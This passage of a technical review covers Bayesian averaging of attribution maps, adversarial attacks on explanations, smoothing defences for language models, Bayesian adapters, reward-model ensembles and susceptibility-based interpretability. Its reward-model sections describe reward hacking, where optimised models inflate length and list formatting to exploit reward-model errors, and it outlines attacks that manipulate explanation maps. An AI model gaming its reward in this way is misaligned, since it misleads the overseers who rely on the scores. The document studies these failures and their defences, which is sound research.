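- The top-k attack lowers the total relevance of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map.
- The target-region attack raises the total relevance of a randomly chosen region.
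- The beta attack, from Dombrowski and colleagues, pushes the map towards the map of another image while keeping the output almost constant.

The Bayesian maps were also more stable under these attacks. This result is better evidence than the results of the attacks on predictions, because averaging gradients is correct for the first two methods. Both change a sum of relevances, and the gradient of the average of such sums is the average of their gradients.

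The direct attacks were still fairly weak. Each ran for ten steps, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues used 300. The first two methods moved each pixel by 0.5 per step. If the limit was 0.2, as in the attacks on predictions, every step with a nonzero gradient pushed the pixel to one end of its allowed range, so the search could not make fine adjustments. For the beta attack, the paper reports overlap for the top 60% of pixels, where unrelated maps already score about 0.6. The beta attack also targets the distance between maps, and *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* found that attacks on the ranking of features manipulate explanations more effectively.

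The comparison also lacks an important baseline, a deep ensemble of the same size. An average of 100 maps should fluctuate less than a single map, whatever the source of the 100 networks, so the comparison cannot show that the posterior matters without that baseline.

No published study appears to have repeated these explanation tests with corrected attacks. Feng and colleagues' re-evaluation covered labels and uncertainty but not attribution maps. A repeat study should follow the earlier checklist for averaged predictions and also attack the averaged map itself, in many small steps. Until then, the claim that Bayesian averaging protects explanations from attack is plausible for small images but unconfirmed.

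### Whose decision does the average explain?

The main objection to an averaged map is that it explains a different model from the one in use. Suppose a hospital runs one network on its scans, and an engineer trains 99 more and averages the maps of all 100 to get a stable explanation. If only the deployed network relies on a scanner label, the label's relevance in the mean map is about a hundredth of what it is in that network's own map. The mean map is therefore stable but misrepresents how the deployed network made its decision.

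Sampling with dropout can cause the same problem with only one trained network. Dropout is normally off when a network is in use, so the hospital uses the full network, while the mean map over random dropout masks explains an average of thinned ones. Bykov and colleagues found similar scores for the mean map and the mean-weight network, but two maps can locate a digit equally well and still rank its pixels differently.

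One reply is to deploy the average, so that the system predicts with the mean output of the sampled networks. By the earlier lemma, the mean of their maps explains exactly that output. This also partly addresses the worry about the trousers. The mean map may describe a strategy that no single network uses, but it correctly shows how a small change to the input affects the averaged score. The clusters instead show which patterns the individual networks learned.

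Predicting with the average of N sampled networks takes N times the computation of predicting with one. The explanation maps must also come from the networks that made the prediction, or from enough new samples that the difference is negligible.

The lemma does not cover the epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules, because they are not linear. The averaged maps in Carbone and colleagues' experiments are therefore not exact explanations of the averaged prediction. Percentile maps don't explain it either, because a percentile of a sum is generally not the sum of the percentiles. They are useful for describing disagreement among the samples, alongside a mean map that explains the prediction.

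If deploying the average takes too much compute, the deployed network's own map should be presented first, and the average map can show which parts of it other networks share. If the two maps have a low cosine similarity, the average map should not be presented as the reason for the decision.

### How many samples, and how to report their spread

Bykov and colleagues found that 100 samples were enough for a stable overall picture of the uncertainty. The number needed for a reproducible mean map depends on how similar the individual maps are. By the earlier cosine formula, two means of 100 maps each have an expected cosine of 0.98 if the average cosine between single maps is 0.3, but 0.84 if it is 0.05.

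Estimating percentiles takes more samples than estimating the mean. With 100 independent samples, the estimated 5th percentile typically falls between the true 3rd and 7th. With ten, it is roughly the smallest value, which lies above the true 5th percentile 60% of the time. Rare strategies are also easy to miss. A strategy found in 2% of the posterior is absent from ten samples 82% of the time and from a hundred samples 13% of the time.

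A report should state whether it gives the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation across samples measures how much the networks' explanations differ, and it does not shrink as the number of samples N grows. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by √N, measures how precisely the mean is known. For a pixel with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error with 100 samples is 0.04, so the mean is well established even though the explanations differ strongly.

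*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) divides each pixel's mean by its standard deviation to combine the mean and the spread in one map. It uses this map to find the few points that an attacker has altered in a radar image. According to the paper, this does not work for attacks that change every pixel slightly. In the table of four pixels, the ratio is 1 for the second pixel and 0.58 for the third, although both have the same mean. But a pixel with a mean of only 0.001 has a ratio of 10 if its standard deviation is 0.0001, so the ratio map should appear beside the mean map, not replace it.

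A practical report would give the mean map, the 5th and 95th percentile maps, the number of samples and the sampling method. If the maps form groups that reappear in a second batch of samples, the report should also give each group's average map and the share of samples in it. A simple way to check that there are enough samples is to split them into two halves and compare the summaries.

The method matters because the spread of the samples describes the approximate posterior, which may differ from the true one. Pituk et al. (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?*, found that variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and SGLD all fail to update on new data in the consistent way a true posterior would. Agreement among 95% of the samples therefore should not be read as a 95% probability that the pixel matters.

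## Applying the averages to language models and reward models

Most of the networks described so far were small and took images or tables as input. Language models take text, and a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to the input. Language models also have billions of weights, too many for the samplers described earlier to explore the full posterior.

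### Noise for text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. These numbers are continuous, so Gaussian noise can be added to them. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) proposes a defence called RESTA (randomized embedding smoothing and token aggregation). RESTA makes several copies of the user's message, adds independent noise to the embedding of every token in each copy, and combines the tokens that the model produces from them. With n copies, this takes roughly n times as much computation as ordinary generation.

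Much of a token's meaning may lie in the direction of its embedding, so the paper also considers noise that only stretches or shrinks the embedding, and noise at right angles to it. Suppose an embedding has 4,096 entries and length 1, and σ is 0.02. Ordinary noise has a typical length of 1.28, and the noisy embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the original. Noise at right angles has almost the same effect, because it lacks just one of the 4,096 directions. Stretching noise changes the embedding's length by about 2% and doesn't change its direction.

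The theorem behind randomized smoothing also applies to embeddings, but its guarantee is of little use here. With σ = 0.02 and 10,000 unanimous votes, the largest certified radius is 0.064, while replacing a token with an unrelated one moves its embedding by about 1.4, so the certificate would not cover even one changed word. Raising σ to 0.5 would give a large enough radius, but the noise would be 32 times as long as the embedding.

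Random edits fit text better. *CluCERT* (2025) makes many copies of a sentence, masks random words in each, replaces them with words of similar meaning, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The simplest guarantee applies when words are masked but not replaced. Suppose each copy masks each word independently with probability 0.8. If an attacker changes two words, both are masked in 64% of the copies, and those copies are the same as before. The attack can therefore change at most 36% of the votes, so a label with 95% of them keeps its majority. Changing three words could affect 49% of the votes and overturn that majority. The classifier also has to recognise the label from about a fifth of the words. CluCERT's replacements depend on the original words, so the argument needs adjusting to cover them.

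Voting is harder when the model writes free text, because a hundred copies of a question may produce a hundred differently worded answers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to sort the answers, either into harmful and harmless or into groups with the same meaning, and then takes the vote over the groups. The guarantee has to allow for the second model's error rate. If it classifies 90% of the answers as harmless and is wrong about at most 5% of all answers, at least 85% are actually harmless.

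### A posterior over small adapters

Developers often adapt a large model to a task without changing its original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds a product BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A have 65,536 entries in total, compared with 16.8 million in W. Bayesian versions treat only B and A, called the adapter, as uncertain. They sample several adapters, run the model with each, and average the predictions.

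Doan, Shamsi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)*, trained several adapters together with a term that pushes them apart, as in the repulsive ensembles described earlier. They tested this mainly on CLIP, a pre-trained image model. The table compares one fully fine-tuned network with five full networks and five adapters, both trained with the repulsive term:

| | One network | Five full networks | Five adapters |
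|---|---|---|---|
| Storage (MB) | 433 | 2,222 | 439 |
| Memory for training (GB) | 5.05 | 8.35 | 4.50 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | 76.9 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| Accuracy on DomainNet, images in varied styles (%) | 69.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 |
| Accuracy on CAMELYON17, tissue slides (%) | 90.3 | 94.0 | 93.6 |

The adapters give most of the benefit of a full ensemble for about a fifth of the storage. A hundred of them needed only 5.19 GB of memory. Doan and colleagues found an exception in adversarial robustness, where adapters did not match full ensembles. Prediction still takes one pass through the large model for every adapter.

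Work on language models has concentrated on calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 points. Expected calibration error is the average of such gaps over different levels of confidence. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this error by up to 84% for models with 7 to 30 billion weights. Compared with standard LoRA, its accuracy was competitive and its training took about 1.2 times as much computation.

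*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) restricts the distribution over adapters to a subspace with only as many dimensions as the adapter's rank, which adds about 1,000 parameters. The method was competitive with larger Bayesian adapters and scaled to a model four times the size of any earlier Bayesian language model. To make such methods easier to compare, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark that includes tests on unfamiliar data.

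Better calibration does not imply more stable answers, because dividing a single model's scores by a constant can also correct overconfidence without changing any top answer. To show that averaging adapters stabilises answers, an experiment would have to build two averages from separate training runs and count how often they disagree. Even then, all the adapters share pre-trained weights, so any error in those weights that fine-tuning does not correct will remain in the average.

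### Why optimising a reward model exploits its errors

People can't judge every answer that a language model gives during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If it scores two answers r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), which is about 88% when the first answer scores two points higher.

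Two common methods use the scores. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that it produces high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Both favour answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the true quality of an answer and the reward model's error are independent normal variables with variance 1, and the system picks the highest-scoring of 32 answers. The winner scores 2.93 above average, but half of that is error, even though the average error over all 32 answers is about zero.

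Averaging several reward models reduces this effect but cannot remove the error they share. If the errors of five reward models have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.6, and the winner's quality rises from 1.46 to 1.64. Infinitely many such models would raise it only to 1.69, while a perfect reward model would reach 2.07.

In this example, more searching always improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. In practice, quality can start to fall while the score keeps rising, which is known as overoptimisation or reward hacking. Training pushes the language model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and the reward model's errors on such answers can be much larger.

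### Averaging several reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports the first systematic test of ensembles against this problem in language models. To avoid collecting human judgements, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights as the "gold" standard and had it label pairs of answers. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, each with a different seed. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

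They combined the five scores in three ways. One was the plain mean and another was the lowest score. The third was the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which penalises disagreement. With λ = 0.5, these rules rate three possible answers as follows:

| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
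| 1 from four, 6 from one | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 from all five | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If one reward model wrongly gives the second answer a high score, the mean still ranks that answer above the first, but the other two rules do not. If all five models wrongly give the third answer a high score, every rule ranks it at the top.

With best-of-n sampling over as many as 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The plain mean showed overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two cautious rules showed none. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

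These results are encouraging, but random label errors are a favourable case for an ensemble because they have no pattern that every reward model would learn. Human preferences may contain such patterns. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data for two of its three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

They also varied whether the reward models shared a pre-training run. They pre-trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on both tasks where they measured disagreement, two reward models from different pre-training runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

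On a summarisation task, the best-of-n summary beat the original model's summary in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with five reward models that shared their pre-training, and 90% with five that did not. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of their errors. Ensembles also did better when a separate language model was the judge, but this second judge detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

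Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. In a task that rewarded helpful replies, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data. Training for good summaries doubled their length, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured these features, so penalising disagreement between the models could not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

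Running five reward models also takes five times the computation. To reduce this, the models can share most of the network, with a separate final layer or adapter for each. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which the adapters resisted reward hacking better. Ramé and colleagues (2024) instead proposed averaging the weights of several reward models and running the result as one network. *UMM-RM* describes this approach as more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

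Weight averaging works best for networks that are close together. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights usually are, but those from different pre-training runs probably aren't. The method therefore saves computation mainly for ensembles that share pre-trained weights, which Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective than ensembles from different pre-training runs.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by every judge. For example, judges who all wrongly add two points for a confident tone give the same scores as accurate judges would if a confident tone really made an answer two points better. No statistic calculated from the scores can distinguish these cases, so an ensemble needs outside evidence of quality.

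They tested five reward models on 120 school mathematics problems, where the correct answers supply that evidence. A small language model generated 32 answers to each problem. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, but the mean of the five scores selected a correct answer for only 10%. Compared with single reward models, the ensemble raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. There was clearer evidence that it reduced the overrating of selected answers. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the scores was reliably better than the mean at selecting correct answers.

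In a separate test, four judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent judges. This corresponds to an average error correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be lower, because Afrin and Shihab measured these errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by all four. Measuring against two unrelated standards, such as an exact answer checker and a learned judge, can remove this bias if the standards' errors are independent.

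### Explaining a model through nearby weights

A newer line of work uses posterior samples to study what the parts of a language model do. It samples only near the trained weights w*, from a local posterior proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average training loss over n examples, β sets how strongly the data count, and γ sets how strongly the samples are pulled back towards w*. The sampler is SGLD, the noisy form of training described earlier.

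Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, use these samples to estimate a quantity called a susceptibility. It links one component of the model, such as an attention head, to one token in its context. Let φ be the rise in the overall loss when only the component's weights change, and let ℓ be the loss on the token. The susceptibility is

χ = −covariance of φ and (ℓ − L).

Suppose φ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three samples, and ℓ − L for a closing bracket is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The covariance is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. Changes that damage the head also make the bracket harder to predict, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive χ suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict. In practice, the researchers subtract each component's average before they interpret the sign.

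Apart from a constant factor, χ is also the rate at which the average of φ would change if the token had slightly more weight in the training data. Extra weight makes settings with a high loss on that token less probable. If those settings have a high φ, the average of φ falls. A susceptibility therefore connects the model's parts to its training data, whereas an attribution map connects one output to its input.

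Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million weights, then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The strongest pattern related to where words begin and end. The second separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. This circuit continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier, and researchers had already identified it by removing heads one at a time. The same separation appeared in all four models trained from different seeds, which is evidence of stability, although the second pattern explained less than 2% of the variance in each layer.

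In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, using 780,000 tokens in context. Tokens with similar susceptibilities formed 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting fell into different clusters, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared one. About half the clusters matched features that a different method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a larger model. Tokens in the same cluster still had similar susceptibilities when the researchers repeated the calculation with models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

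Clustering the larger models directly gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the difficulty of sampling when a model has more weights.

### Do the samples stay close enough?

A local average describes the trained model only if the sampled networks still behave like it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* by studying how Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, predicts closing brackets. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Pulling the samples back strongly enough to preserve the predictions made them reflect only the prior, not the data.

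They therefore used other samplers and rejected any setting that changed the predictions too much. They mainly measured the local learning coefficient, an average that is related to the susceptibility and shows how tightly the data constrain a component's weights. They compared it with the effect of removing each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers. The rankings of components by these two measures had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

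Close to the trained weights, the average rise in loss also differed by only 0.04% from a simple estimate based on second derivatives, so sampling revealed very little beyond the curvature. These results mean that anyone applying the method to a large model should first check that the sampled networks still make the original predictions. They don't refute the susceptibility studies, which measured something else and mostly used much smaller models.

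### Tracing a shared bias to the training data

Susceptibilities may also help with the errors that ensembles of reward models share. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) studied a reward model with 9 billion parameters that favoured long and heavily formatted answers. They tested it on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, and easy ones, where the correct answer is longer or more formatted. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they estimated how giving the pair more weight would change the average loss on both kinds of comparison. They then reweighted the pairs in a way that should make the model rely less on style, and retrained it.

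Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by 14.2 percentage points, averaged over five seeds, but accuracy on the easy ones fell by 14.0, and overall accuracy barely changed. This is roughly what should happen when a model stops using a cue that helps on easy comparisons and hurts on hard ones. The effect was uneven. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for chat questions but stayed at about 29% for programming questions.

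As a side effect, the new weights lowered accuracy on the easy comparisons by 44.1 points for safe questions that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal, since a method that penalises length would tend to weaken those pairs. An ablation experiment confirmed that a small group of them was largely responsible.

This is stronger evidence than a set of plausible clusters, because retraining tested predictions based on the susceptibilities. A simpler reweighting based only on length did much worse. But the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the new weights and to measure the improvement. The method also assumes that ordinary training ends at the solutions the posterior favours, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

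None of these studies shows that averaging improves the attribution maps of a large language model. The adapter studies measured predictions and confidence, the reward-model studies measured scores, and susceptibilities explain how components relate to training data. It is therefore uncertain whether the stability gains found in small image and tabular networks carry over to explanations of large language models.
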